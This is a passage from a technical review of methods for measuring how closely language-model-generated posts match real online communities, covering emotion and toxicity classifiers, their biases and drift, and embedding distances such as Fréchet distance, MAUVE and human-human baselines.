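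The yardstick also shows a weakness of the measure. Opponents in a political argument can be angry and hopeful in similar proportions but angry about opposite things, so high agreement with conservatives doesn't mean that a model writes like a conservative. For the six diet and body-image communities, a six-by-six table comparing each finetuned model with every human corpus would be useful. If the keto model agreed as well with the body-image community as with its own, its agreement score would be little evidence that it had captured anything specific to keto. The human-human floor, calculated from two samples of a community's own tweets, would show what score to expect from a near-perfect match.

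He and colleagues compared emotions topic by topic, averaged the results, and adjusted for how similar the emotions are. In the plain formula, replacing joy with love makes as much difference as replacing it with anger. They therefore placed the emotions on Plutchik's wheel, a psychological model in which related emotions lie close together, and weighted the distributions so that neighbouring emotions partly count as each other.

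The human tweets seldom mention the 27 topics, so Chu and colleagues had little choice but to pool all of each community's tweets. They found that the finetuned tweets matched the human tweets better than the prompted ones did in most of the six communities. The difference was statistically significant in all six, which implies that the prompted tweets really were closer in the remaining communities. But with thousands of tweets in each corpus, even a tiny difference is significant, so the size of each difference is more informative than its significance.

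### What averaging and normalising hide

Adding up emotion scores over a corpus hides which emotions occur together in a post. Suppose half the tweets about weight-loss drugs celebrate lost pounds and score 1 for joy, while the other half complain about shortages and score 1 for anger. The emotion distribution is (0.5, 0.5). A model that makes every tweet half pleased and half annoyed, with scores of 0.5 and 0.5, has the same distribution. The agreement is a perfect 1, although no generated tweet matches a real one in mood. A simple remedy is to compare how the scores for each emotion are spread over the posts, since the human anger scores here are all 0 or 1 and the generated ones are all 0.5. Researchers can also count how often pairs of emotions appear in the same post.

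Dividing by the total removes information about how strong the emotions are. If the average human tweet scores 0.60 for anger and 0.40 for joy, and the average generated tweet scores 0.06 and 0.04, both corpora have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The agreement is again 1, although the generated tweets are almost emotionless. A classifier with a neutral category would detect this difference, as would comparing the totals before dividing.

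This gap is serious because language models seem especially prone to toning down emotion. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change, evenly across the months of their collection. They had four models from 2024 (Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) continue each text as if they were its author, and also reply to it without further instructions. A classifier with seven emotion categories, including neutral, labelled the originals and the output.

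When Gemma continued angry Reddit comments, 34% of the continuations were also angry. Continuations kept the original emotion 38% of the time for fear, 22% for disgust, 13% for sadness and 10% for joy, and many of the rest were neutral. In Gemma's replies, more than half of the texts in every emotional category turned neutral. Most output from the four models also scored lower than the human texts on anger, fear, disgust and joy.

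The share of texts labelled as angry rose in every case, so the change was not just a general softening. For example, 21% of Gemma's replies to disgusted comments were angry. The models seem to have expressed anger more often but more mildly.

The reply task also lacks a fair human comparison. Xu and colleagues compared each reply with the comment it answered, but people's actual replies would have been a better reference. A person may well answer a furious comment calmly, so a calm reply is not evidence that the model failed to sound human. The continuation task has less of this problem because the model writes as the original author. None of the four models was finetuned on the discussions, so the results describe the behavior that finetuning has to change.

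### Toxicity scores and their distributions

Chu and colleagues measured toxicity with Detoxify, a freely available set of classifiers. Its developers trained it on comments from Wikipedia and news sites that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had released for three public competitions. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Detoxify scores each text from 0 to 1. The score reflects the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic, so a tweet that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as offensive as one that scores 0.4.

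In most communities, a few hostile posts stand out from a mass of harmless ones, and an average toxicity score would hide this. A forum where every post scores 0.10 has the same average as one where nine posts in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 1. Chu and colleagues therefore plotted the whole distribution of scores for each community and each corpus. By visual comparison, the finetuned tweets matched the human distribution more closely than the prompted ones did for most communities, though there were exceptions, as with emotion. The anti-eating-disorder community had the most toxic tweets.

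Chu and colleagues left tweets that scored below 0.05 out of the plots for clarity and to reduce noise. This makes the higher scores easier to see, but it can hide the main difference between two corpora. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 human tweets score above 0.05, compared with 10 out of 1,000 generated tweets, and the scores above 0.05 are distributed the same way in both. If each curve shows proportions of the remaining tweets, the curves will be identical, even though the community is ten times as likely as the model to produce a hostile tweet. Anyone who uses a cut-off should therefore report the share of posts below it for each corpus.

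A numerical distance would be easier to compare across communities than a pair of curves. Two common choices are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the Wasserstein distance. For the first, one calculates what share of each corpus scores at or below every possible value, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. For the second, one asks how far the scores must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the two corpora are equally large, this means sorting both sets of scores, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. Here is a small invented example with five posts per corpus:

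| Corpus | Toxicity scores | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from human | Wasserstein distance from human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Model B | 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Model A never writes anything really hostile, while Model B does so exactly as often as people and is otherwise just as harmless. Most researchers would prefer Model B, which also has the smaller Wasserstein distance. Its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is much larger than Model A's, because four of the five human posts score 0.05 or lower and none of Model B's do. However, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the classifier's developers stretched or squeezed the scale. This is an advantage because the scale has no fixed meaning. Reporting both distances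 along with the share of clearly toxic posts would take one line per community.

### Agents that are more toxic than the people they imitate

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, the study that found inflated use of partisan hashtags, also found that language models can be too toxic under some conditions, rather than too polite as in the climate study. It simulated 1,186 X users who took part in discussions of the 2024 US presidential election, using six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Each simulated user replied to a tweet that the real user had answered. In one condition, the prompt gave only an estimate of the user's political leaning. In the other, it contained the username, the biography and 30 of the user's tweets.

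The researchers counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.6 on Perspective API, Jigsaw's online scoring service. About 5% of the human replies were toxic. When the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, all six models produced few toxic replies. Toxicity rose when the prompt included the user's tweets, and the two Google models then produced toxic replies at a higher rate than humans. The researchers suggest that examples of a user's hostile tweets can weaken the effect of safety training.

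A second analysis compared each generated reply with the particular user it imitated. For a reply with toxicity *t*, the researchers calculated the share of the 30 tweets in the prompt that were no more toxic:

*P*(*t*) = (number of the 30 tweets with toxicity ≤ *t*) / 30

If the reply were another tweet by the same person, each rank among the 31 texts would be equally likely. About half the replies would be more toxic than the user's typical tweet, and about one in 31, or 3%, would be the most toxic. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, most models instead had scores centred above the 50th percentile. The Google models' scores were spread fairly evenly but had a sharp peak at the 100th percentile, so an unusual number of their replies were at least as toxic as anything in the prompt.

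The two analyses give different impressions of some models. A reply can be ruder than most of a mild user's tweets and still score well below 0.6, so a model may overshoot its users without producing many toxic replies. This is another reason to compare whole distributions instead of shares above one threshold. Some of the overshoot may also occur because people are more hostile when replying to a political tweet than in the rest of their posts. The percentile of the user's real reply among the same 30 tweets would show how much of the overshoot comes from this.

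The two studies suggest that prompted models tend to write posts that are too mild when the prompt contains no examples, but may exaggerate the worst of any examples they are given. The baseline in the Twitter study had 250 tweets in its prompt, so its output could have been either more or less toxic than the group's own tweets.

### When the classifier misreads the posts

He and colleagues acknowledge that their emotion classifier makes mistakes, but argue that these have limited effect because they apply the same classifier to both corpora and look only at differences. The argument works if the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rate in both. Suppose it labels 80% of angry posts and 10% of other posts as angry. If 50% of human posts and 30% of generated posts are angry, it will label 45% and 31% as angry. The measured difference is then 14 points instead of 20, but in the right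 direction.

Suppose that many of the angry human posts are sarcastic, while the model's angry posts are direct. The classifier might then detect only 50% of the angry human posts. It would label 30% of the human corpus and 31% of the generated one as angry, so a large difference would look like a close match. Errors that differ between the corpora can also create a difference where there is none.

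Sarcasm is a plausible cause of such errors. A tweet like "Oh great, another miracle diet" uses a joyful word to express irritation, and the eleven emotions in the Twitter study don't include sarcasm or amusement. A researcher could add "sarcasm" to the list of names, since Demux can score emotions it wasn't trained on, but it scores them less accurately. When Chochlakis and colleagues left joy out of the training data, the F1 score for joy fell from 0.86 to 0.58. When they left out anger, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.43.

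Toxicity classifiers are known to be biased by dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. People were less likely to label such tweets offensive when told which dialect the author was probably using. The review also cites research that found this bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

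If a group writes in African American English and a model imitates its opinions in standard English, the human posts may get higher toxicity scores without being any ruder. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model is too polite. Finetuning might bring the scores closer together just by teaching the model the dialect, which would make it match the group's style more closely but not its level of hostility.

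In-group slang causes similar errors. According to *unbiased toxic roberta*, Hugging Face's documentation page for one of the Detoxify models, the classifier will probably label a comment with swearing as toxic whatever its tone or intent, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating. Friends who swear at each other affectionately will therefore look hostile, while hostile expressions that outsiders don't recognise may get low scores. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's developers write that their models are likely to fail on unfamiliar kinds of toxic language, and recommend further training on data from the intended use. Such training seems clearly needed for eating disorder communities, which use coded words partly to evade moderators.

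*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) documents similar problems in a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service. Perspective API often flags slurs that a group uses for itself and misses hate that depends on background knowledge. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. On tweets from the US Congress, its scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human labels of political incivility, whatever the threshold. It also scores each text in isolation, so a teasing reply to a friend gets the same score as an insult to a stranger if the wording is identical.

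### Scoring machine text

All these classifiers were trained on human-written comments. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) argues that Perspective API is unlikely to give meaningful scores to generated text that differs much from those comments in length, topic or style. Tests against human judges have given mixed results. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, three of the researchers labelled a sample of the chatbots' output by majority vote. Perspective API flagged 64% of the texts they labelled toxic, and 53% of all the texts it flagged had that label. The researchers still judged it accurate enough for their purposes.

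*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) reports much better results on text that models generated about images. With a threshold of 0.3, Perspective API and three human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 on one subset of the output and 0.72 on another, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this agreement is among the humans themselves.

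The contrast suggests that accuracy depends on the kind of text and the threshold, so a good result in one study does not carry over to another. It would be more useful to have people label a few hundred posts from each corpus, without telling them which are real, and then calculate the classifier's error rates for each corpus. The defence by He and colleagues holds if the rates are similar, and if they differ, researchers can use them to correct the scores. Checking the classifier matters beyond the toxicity comparison because a discriminator can also use toxicity as one cue to recognise machine text.

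### Scoring services that change or close

The same text can get a different toxicity score a few years later. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a public collection of about 100,000 text fragments that others had scored with Perspective API before September 2020. By February 2023, the number scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores was 0.097, which is more than the distance between people and Model B in the invented example above.

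Such changes can reverse conclusions. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored output from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd in the ranking for low toxicity. They recommend scoring all texts again at the same time and recording the date. Researchers who scored their human corpus one year and their generated corpus the next could mistake an update for a difference between people and models.

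The Perspective API will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody can score new simulated replies on the scale that *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* used. Researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective, because Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

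Anyone can download Detoxify and keep the same version, so researchers can still repeat the toxicity comparison in the Twitter study. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that it inherits Jigsaw's concept of toxicity along with the training data. They also see problems with the other replacements. OpenAI's moderation service may change while keeping the same name, as Perspective API did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models, let users define violations in a prompt. That would help with a community's own norms, but two studies with different prompts would not be measuring the same thing.

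### Toxicity and harm

A comparison based on toxicity alone would miss much of what makes the pro-eating-disorder community worrying, because a polite post can still do harm. One of the human tweets that Chu and colleagues used for training says that, most of the time, all the writer wants is to be skinny. A toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score because it contains nothing rude, but in a community that encourages restrictive eating it may reinforce a dangerous wish. The anti-eating-disorder community, which criticises others for promoting unhealthy behaviour, has the highest toxicity scores of the six communities.

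No classifier for this kind of harm existed, so the researchers worked with eating-disorder experts to define it. They defined harm as promoting or glorifying unhealthy dieting and the objectification of bodies, and divided harmful tweets into three categories: objectification of the body, relationship to food and exercise, and self-disclosure. Two annotators with expertise in eating disorders labelled 360 tweets, with 20 human, 20 finetuned and 20 prompted tweets from each community. They first decided whether a tweet was harmful and then chose a category.

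The annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.453 on whether a tweet was harmful and 0.617 on the category. Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement between two people:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose each annotator called 20% of the tweets harmful. They would agree on 68% of the tweets by chance (4% harmful and 64% harmless). A kappa of 0.453 would then mean that they agreed on about 82% and disagreed on about 63 of the 360 tweets. The paper's discussion of limitations gives a different range for kappa, from 0.384 to 0.519, which does not include the 0.617. The paper attributes the disagreement to definitions that were still developing and to posts that normalise harmful behaviour subtly.

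Both annotators placed the same 41 tweets in a harm category. Chu and colleagues conclude that the finetuned tweets reproduce the community's mix of categories better than the prompted ones do. This may be true, but the sample is small. If the 41 tweets are spread evenly over the three corpora, each has about 14, and a category that accounts for a third of those has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. The sample is also too small to compare individual communities, which would have about seven tweets each, or two or three per corpus.

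A model could match the mix of harm categories perfectly and still write harmful tweets twice as often as members do, or half as often. The rate of harmful tweets would probably matter more to a moderator who wants to test a filter on simulated posts. If a fifth of tweets are harmful, estimating that rate for a single community to within five percentage points would require about 250 labelled tweets per corpus, compared with the 20 in the Twitter study.

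## How far apart are the human and generated texts in embedding space?

Emotion and toxicity scores cover only traits for which someone has built a classifier. An embedding is a list of numbers that reflects many features of a text at once, including its subject, wording and tone. Researchers can therefore compare two corpora without deciding in advance what to look for. But the individual numbers have no agreed meaning, so a large distance between two corpora does not show how they differ.

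### From a post to a point

Researchers embed a post by averaging the lists of numbers that a language model computes for the post's tokens, or by keeping only the last token's list. Posts with similar content usually get similar numbers. "Ozempic costs too much now" should lie closer to "can't afford my weight-loss shot" than to "best keto pizza ever", although the first two share no words.

If each list had only two numbers, you could draw each post as a point on paper and each corpus as a cloud of points. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculations are the same. Chu and colleagues used BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, to embed each community's own tweets and the tweets that finetuned and prompted models generated for that community.

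Comparing two posts is fairly easy, for example by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, but comparing two clouds of embeddings is harder. Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022) call comparing clouds an open problem in *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, and they tested eight measures for it. The Twitter study used their software and one of these measures, the Fréchet distance.

### The Fréchet distance

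The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its centre and its shape, and ignores everything else. Let μ be the average embedding of a corpus. Let Σ be its covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies between posts and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. For the human corpus *H* and a generated corpus *G*,

Fréchet distance = ‖μ_H − μ_G‖² + Tr(Σ_H + Σ_G − 2(Σ_H Σ_G)^½)

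The first term is the squared distance between the two centres. The second compares the spreads, and Tr means adding up the diagonal of the matrix. If each embedding were a single number with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the formula would reduce to

Fréchet distance = (m_H − m_G)² + (s_H − s_G)²

Suppose the human posts have a mean of 0, the generated posts have a mean of 1, and both have the same spread. The distance is (0 − 1)² = 1. If both means are 0, but the standard deviation is 2 for the human posts and 1 for the generated posts, the distance is (2 − 1)² = 1. The distance is therefore the same for a model that writes about somewhat different things from the group, with the right amount of variety, as for a model that is right on average but whose posts are too much alike.

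These faults need different fixes, but the score does not distinguish between them. Kour and colleagues make the same criticism, that the distance shows that two sets of texts differ but not how. Reporting the two terms separately would help.

Two corpora can also have a distance of 0 and still differ. If half the posts on a forum praise a diet drug and half condemn it, with embeddings of +1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A model that writes mostly lukewarm posts, with embeddings in a bell curve, has a distance of 0 from the forum if its mean and standard deviation are the same. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) calls the distance a pseudometric, meaning it can be zero for two different distributions.

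In *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are*, Ackerman, Kour and Farchi (2023) generated 300 points in three groups, made a slightly jittered copy, and moved a tenth of the copied points further and further away from their group. The Fréchet distance between the original and the copy rose slowly at first, while the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set rose fairly steadily from the start. So if a model goes slightly wrong in one post out of ten, its Fréchet distance may barely change.

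However, nearest neighbours have a worse weakness, which is that the average distance can be small even when the proportions of topics are badly wrong. In the earlier example of a forum with 70% recipes and 30% complaints, suppose a model writes 99% recipes and 1% complaints. With enough posts, every human complaint has a generated complaint nearby, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is small. The Fréchet distance would reflect the wrong proportions because the centre of the cloud has moved.

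Kour and colleagues mixed two collections of short texts, such as banking queries and requests to a digital assistant, in gradually changing proportions and checked whether the measured distance grew with the true difference in the mix. The Fréchet distance did well, though a cluster-based measure called MAUVE (explained below) did better. All of these texts were written by people, and the collections came from clearly different domains, which makes them easier to tell apart than a keto forum and a good imitation of it.

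### The effect of sample size

The Fréchet distance is biased upward in small samples. Even if a model wrote exactly like the group, the average embedding of a few thousand posts would differ slightly from the true average. The distance squares these differences, so they add up instead of cancelling.

If one of the numbers in the embedding has variance *v*, its average over *N* generated posts has an expected squared error of *v*/*N*. With 768 numbers that each have a variance of 1, this error adds an average of 768/*N* to the first term of the formula, and so to the distance. That is 0.13 for 6,000 posts and 1.28 for 600. Sampling the human posts adds a similar amount.

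*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the expected score is roughly the true distance plus *K*/*N*, where *K* depends on the model, so comparing all models at the same sample size does not solve the problem. In the calculation above, a model with more varied output has a larger *v* and so a larger penalty, even though the measure is supposed to reward variety. Chong and Forsyth trained two image generators of identical design and found that the first scored better at one sample size and the second at another. *Demystifying MMD GANs* gives examples in which the model that is truly closer usually gets the worse score, and proves that no estimator of this distance can be unbiased for all distributions.

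Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to compute the distance for several sample sizes, plot it against 1/*N*, and extend the line to 1/*N* = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample. When they applied this to 50,000 images, it accurately predicted the distance for 100,000. The method isn't specific to images, so researchers could also use it for posts.

Technical choices can matter as much as the sample. According to a review, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), resizing images with different software can produce vastly different scores. For texts, researchers must choose an embedding model, where to cut off long posts, and how to combine the token embeddings. Doubling every number in the embeddings would quadruple the Fréchet distance. A distance of 0.5 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and researchers can compare it only with other distances from the same procedure.

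### The distances in the Twitter study

The final version of the study by Chu and colleagues reports these Fréchet distances from each community's human tweets:

| Community | Prompted baseline | Finetuned model | Change with finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 | −58% |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 0.84 | 0.42 | −50% |
| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 | −41% |
| Pro-eating-disorder | 1.16 | 0.82 | −29% |
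| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 1.11 | 0.82 | −26% |
| Weight loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 | +121% |

In five of the six communities, the finetuned tweets are closer to the human tweets than the prompted ones are. For weight loss drugs, the finetuned tweets are more than twice as far from the human tweets as the prompted ones are, and their distance is the largest in the table. Finetuning reduces the average distance from 1.08 to 0.88 across all six communities, and from 1.11 to 0.66 when weight loss drugs are excluded.

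Chu and colleagues do not explain the exception. One possibility is that the human tweets in this community are mostly about Ozempic and its price and supply, while the models had to write about 27 topics. The prompted baseline had the same topics, but the 250 real tweets in its prompt may have kept it closer to Ozempic. Alternatively, a minority of the finetuned model's tweets may have been very strange, which can inflate the covariance term. Reporting the formula's two terms separately would help to decide between these explanations.

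Sampling bias probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 0.50 versus 1.19, provided that both generated corpora contained about 6,000 tweets. It is a stronger reason to avoid comparing rows, because the human corpora range from 2,900 to 10,000 tweets. The table also lacks a baseline distance between human samples from the same community. The finetuned model's 0.50 would be far above that baseline if two random halves of the keto community's tweets were 0.05 apart, but close to it if they were 0.40 apart.

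### Clusters instead of averages: MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to account for both errors described earlier, in which a model writes text that people would not write (Type I) or fails to write text that they do (Type II). The calculation has four steps.

1. Embed all human and generated texts with a language model, such as GPT-2.
2. Pool the embeddings and sort them into *k* clusters of similar texts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
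3. Count what share of each corpus falls into each cluster. This gives a human distribution *P* and a generated distribution *Q*, each with only *k* values.
4. Compare both with mixtures of the two, and summarise the results in one number.

As in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mixtures keep the results finite. Let *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q* be a mixture that contains a share λ of the human distribution. For every λ between 0 and 1, one plots a point with the coordinates

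x = exp(−c × KL(*Q*‖*R*)) and y = exp(−c × KL(*P*‖*R*))

where *c* is a constant that the researcher chooses. The points form a curve called the divergence frontier, and MAUVE is the area under it. The area is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.

In the earlier example, the forum has 70% recipes and 30% complaints, and the model writes only recipes. With two clusters, *P* = (0.7, 0.3) and *Q* = (1, 0). When λ is close to 0, the mixture is almost entirely recipes. The model's posts fit it almost perfectly, so x is close to 1, but the human complaints have almost no probability under it, so y is close to 0. When λ is close to 1, the mixture is nearly the human distribution, so y is close to 1. With *c* = 1, x is then close to 0.7, and the area under the whole curve is 0.96. With *c* = 5, the area is 0.57 for the same posts. MAUVE scores are therefore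 comparable only if the researchers used the same *c*.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence uses just one point of this curve, the one for λ = ½, whereas MAUVE uses the whole curve.

The curve is closely related to precision and recall, though the terms mean something slightly different here than for a classifier. Precision is the share of generated texts that resemble human ones, and recall is the share of human texts that resemble generated ones. The model that writes only recipes has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7. Reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting a single distance because readers can see which error the model makes.

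A common rule for judging whether texts from two corpora are similar draws a ball around each text in one corpus, large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same corpus, and counts a text from the other corpus as covered if it falls inside any ball. A follow-up paper, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), found that this rule gave misleading results for generated text. The paper tested different values of *p* in nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Earlier work suggests that a *p* of 0.90 to 0.95 produces the most human-like text and *p* = 1 the most diverse. The rule gave the opposite result, with the best precision at *p* = 1 and the best recall at *p* = 0.9. MAUVE showed the expected pattern.

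### What the clusters respond to

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that MAUVE agrees well with human judgements of text quality because it uses clusters. Its designers had attributed the agreement to the divergence frontier. The study compared text from eight systems (four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods), using 5,000 texts per system and 500 clusters. Every divergence tested agreed better with human judgements when computed on clusters than when computed from estimated probabilities of whole texts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence on clusters did slightly better than MAUVE's own formula.

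Clustering discards information, though. The divergence between two distributions of texts splits exactly into two parts:

KL(texts) = KL(clusters) + KL(texts within clusters)

A cluster-based measure leaves out the second part, the difference within clusters. If all complaints about keto fall into one cluster, for example, the measure doesn't count any difference between the members' complaints and the model's. Because neither part can be negative, the result can't exceed the true divergence, apart from sampling error.

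To find out which differences survive, Pimentel and colleagues took 5,000 human-written web texts, used half as the reference, and altered the other half. Shuffling the words or removing common function words such as "that" and "so" greatly increased the divergence. Swapping the first halves of texts, so that each text changed subject in the middle, also increased it. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and the resulting texts diverged less from the reference than text generated by GPT-2 XL. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect than removing the articles.

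This result is mixed for community text. If members of a forum habitually leave out words like "the" and "a" and a model writes in full sentences, a cluster-based measure might barely detect the difference, although any regular reader would notice it. Pimentel and colleagues also warn that developers could exploit such gaps to get good scores for bad text.

They also tested whether a text's cluster predicts its sentiment, author or topic. Clusters learned from general web text predicted sentiment, but only clusters learned from texts that differed in author or topic predicted those with reasonable accuracy. Researchers who study one community should therefore learn the clusters from its posts and the imitations, as MAUVE does by default. Clusters learned from web text might not separate tweets about dieting, because all of them could fall into the same few clusters.

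### Comparing replies in pairs

Some researchers compare texts one pair at a time. They remove a real reply from a conversation, have the model write a new one, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* and *b* are the two embeddings. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The model's score is the average over all pairs. Several studies of replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit use this method. Unlike a comparison of whole corpora, it can show whether a model generates the right reply in a given context.

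The method requires a reference reply, so it cannot be used in the Twitter study, where no human tweet corresponds to a particular generated one. It also treats the one reply that somebody happened to write as the correct answer. Pillutla and colleagues consider reference-based measures unsuitable for open-ended text because many different continuations are equally plausible.

More seriously, the average similarity can favour bland replies. Suppose half of members' replies to a post about a new diet are enthusiastic and half are scornful, and the embeddings of the two kinds are at right angles. A model that produces the same mix at random will match the real reply half the time (similarity 1) and miss it half the time (similarity 0), for an average of 0.5. A model that always writes something halfway between will be at 45 degrees from every real reply, for an average of 0.71. The second model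 scores higher, although nobody in the community writes like that.

Paired similarity also needs a baseline for the shared topic, since two replies to the same post will be similar whoever wrote them. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, had GPT-4 imitate Reddit users. They averaged the embeddings of each user's real comments and, separately, of the comments GPT-4 wrote in that user's place. They counted how many imitations were more similar to their own original than a random pairing would be. The share was highest when GPT-4 had the user's past comments in its prompt or when it had no history at all. Without any history, GPT-4 had no information about the user, so the similarity presumably came from replying in the same threads. The best baseline would be another person's reply to the same post.

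### Simulated users against a real-user floor

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) provide the human-human floor that the Twitter study lacks. They studied people who use AI assistants rather than members of a forum, but their method would work for either. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each conversation, they gave GPT-4o's summary of what the user wanted to a simulator, a language model playing the user. The simulator then had a new conversation with an assistant. They tested 24 simulators.

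The researchers had another language model describe the user's behavior in each conversation without mentioning the specific task. The descriptions covered six aspects: how users make requests, how they respond to answers, what background they provide, their communication style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each message does, such as asking, informing or thanking. The researchers embedded these descriptions instead of the conversations, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and simulated users.

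The floor comes from pairing each real conversation with one by a different real user who had a similar goal. The divergence between these two sets of conversations was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The table shows this floor and some of the simulators, along with results from embedding the raw conversations.

| User | Coding, behavior | Writing, behavior | Coding, raw text | Writing, raw text |
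|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 0.059 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 | 0.054 | 0.282 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained) | 0.247 | 0.531 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 0.349 | 0.411 | 0.170 | 0.361 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 0.042 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.149 | 0.414 |

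GPT-5.4 was among the best simulators, but its divergence was about 9 times the floor for coding and 24 times the floor for writing. Larger models were not consistently better. For example, Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.3 70B.

Two of the simulators were small models trained to act as users. The one from the *HumanLM* study matched the best commercial models on coding. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues finetuned on the human side of real chats, had the lowest divergence of all 24 simulators on writing. Its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test conversations, so Mehri and colleagues advise caution. Training helped most with the aspects on which the prompted models did worst. For communication style in coding, UserLM-8b had a divergence of 0.356, compared with 0.417 for GPT-5.4 and 0.550 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

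The clusters also showed that, on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced the terse, businesslike messages of many real users and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that those users seldom express. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing, because the two models had partly different faults.

Embedding posts directly can be misleading. On raw coding conversations, GPT-5.4 had a divergence of 0.054, so it looked almost like a real user. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to shared words and subjects. The simulator knew what the real user wanted, so both conversations might be about sorting the same list in Python, however differently the two users behaved. The simulators' ranking also changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked better than GPT-5.4 on raw coding conversations but much worse on behavior,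 and UserLM-8b looked the worst of all 24. On writing, raw text still showed a considerable gap.

Tweets from the six diet and body-image communities have the opposite problem, because the human and generated tweets differ in subject. Embeddings that respond strongly to subject will make both models look further from the community than they are in style. It might be fairer to compare descriptions of each tweet's style that leave out its subject.

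A language model wrote the behavior descriptions, so the method depends on their quality. The researchers checked the clusters by showing 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 87% of the time. The ranking of simulators changed little when the researchers used other embedding models, other clustering algorithms, or anywhere from 50 to 2,000 clusters. A simple linear classifier separated the embedded descriptions of real and simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy.

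Some of the gap may still come from the setup, because the real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The floor does not include this difference, since both groups of real users talked to ChatGPT. The floor can also be high. With only one of the two labelling schemes, two groups of real users had a divergence of 0.321 on coding. GPT-5.4's score of 0.627 on coding is therefore about twice the floor, while its lower score of 0.163 on requests is about four times the floor of 0.039.

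In the same data, nearest-neighbour similarity reveals little about how well the simulated users match the real ones. For coding requests, the average similarity between a real user and the nearest other real user was 0.826, compared with 0.815 for the nearest user simulated by GPT-5.4. Almost every real user had a close simulated counterpart, but the simulator produced kinds of behavior in the wrong proportions.

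### Opposing forums in the same cluster

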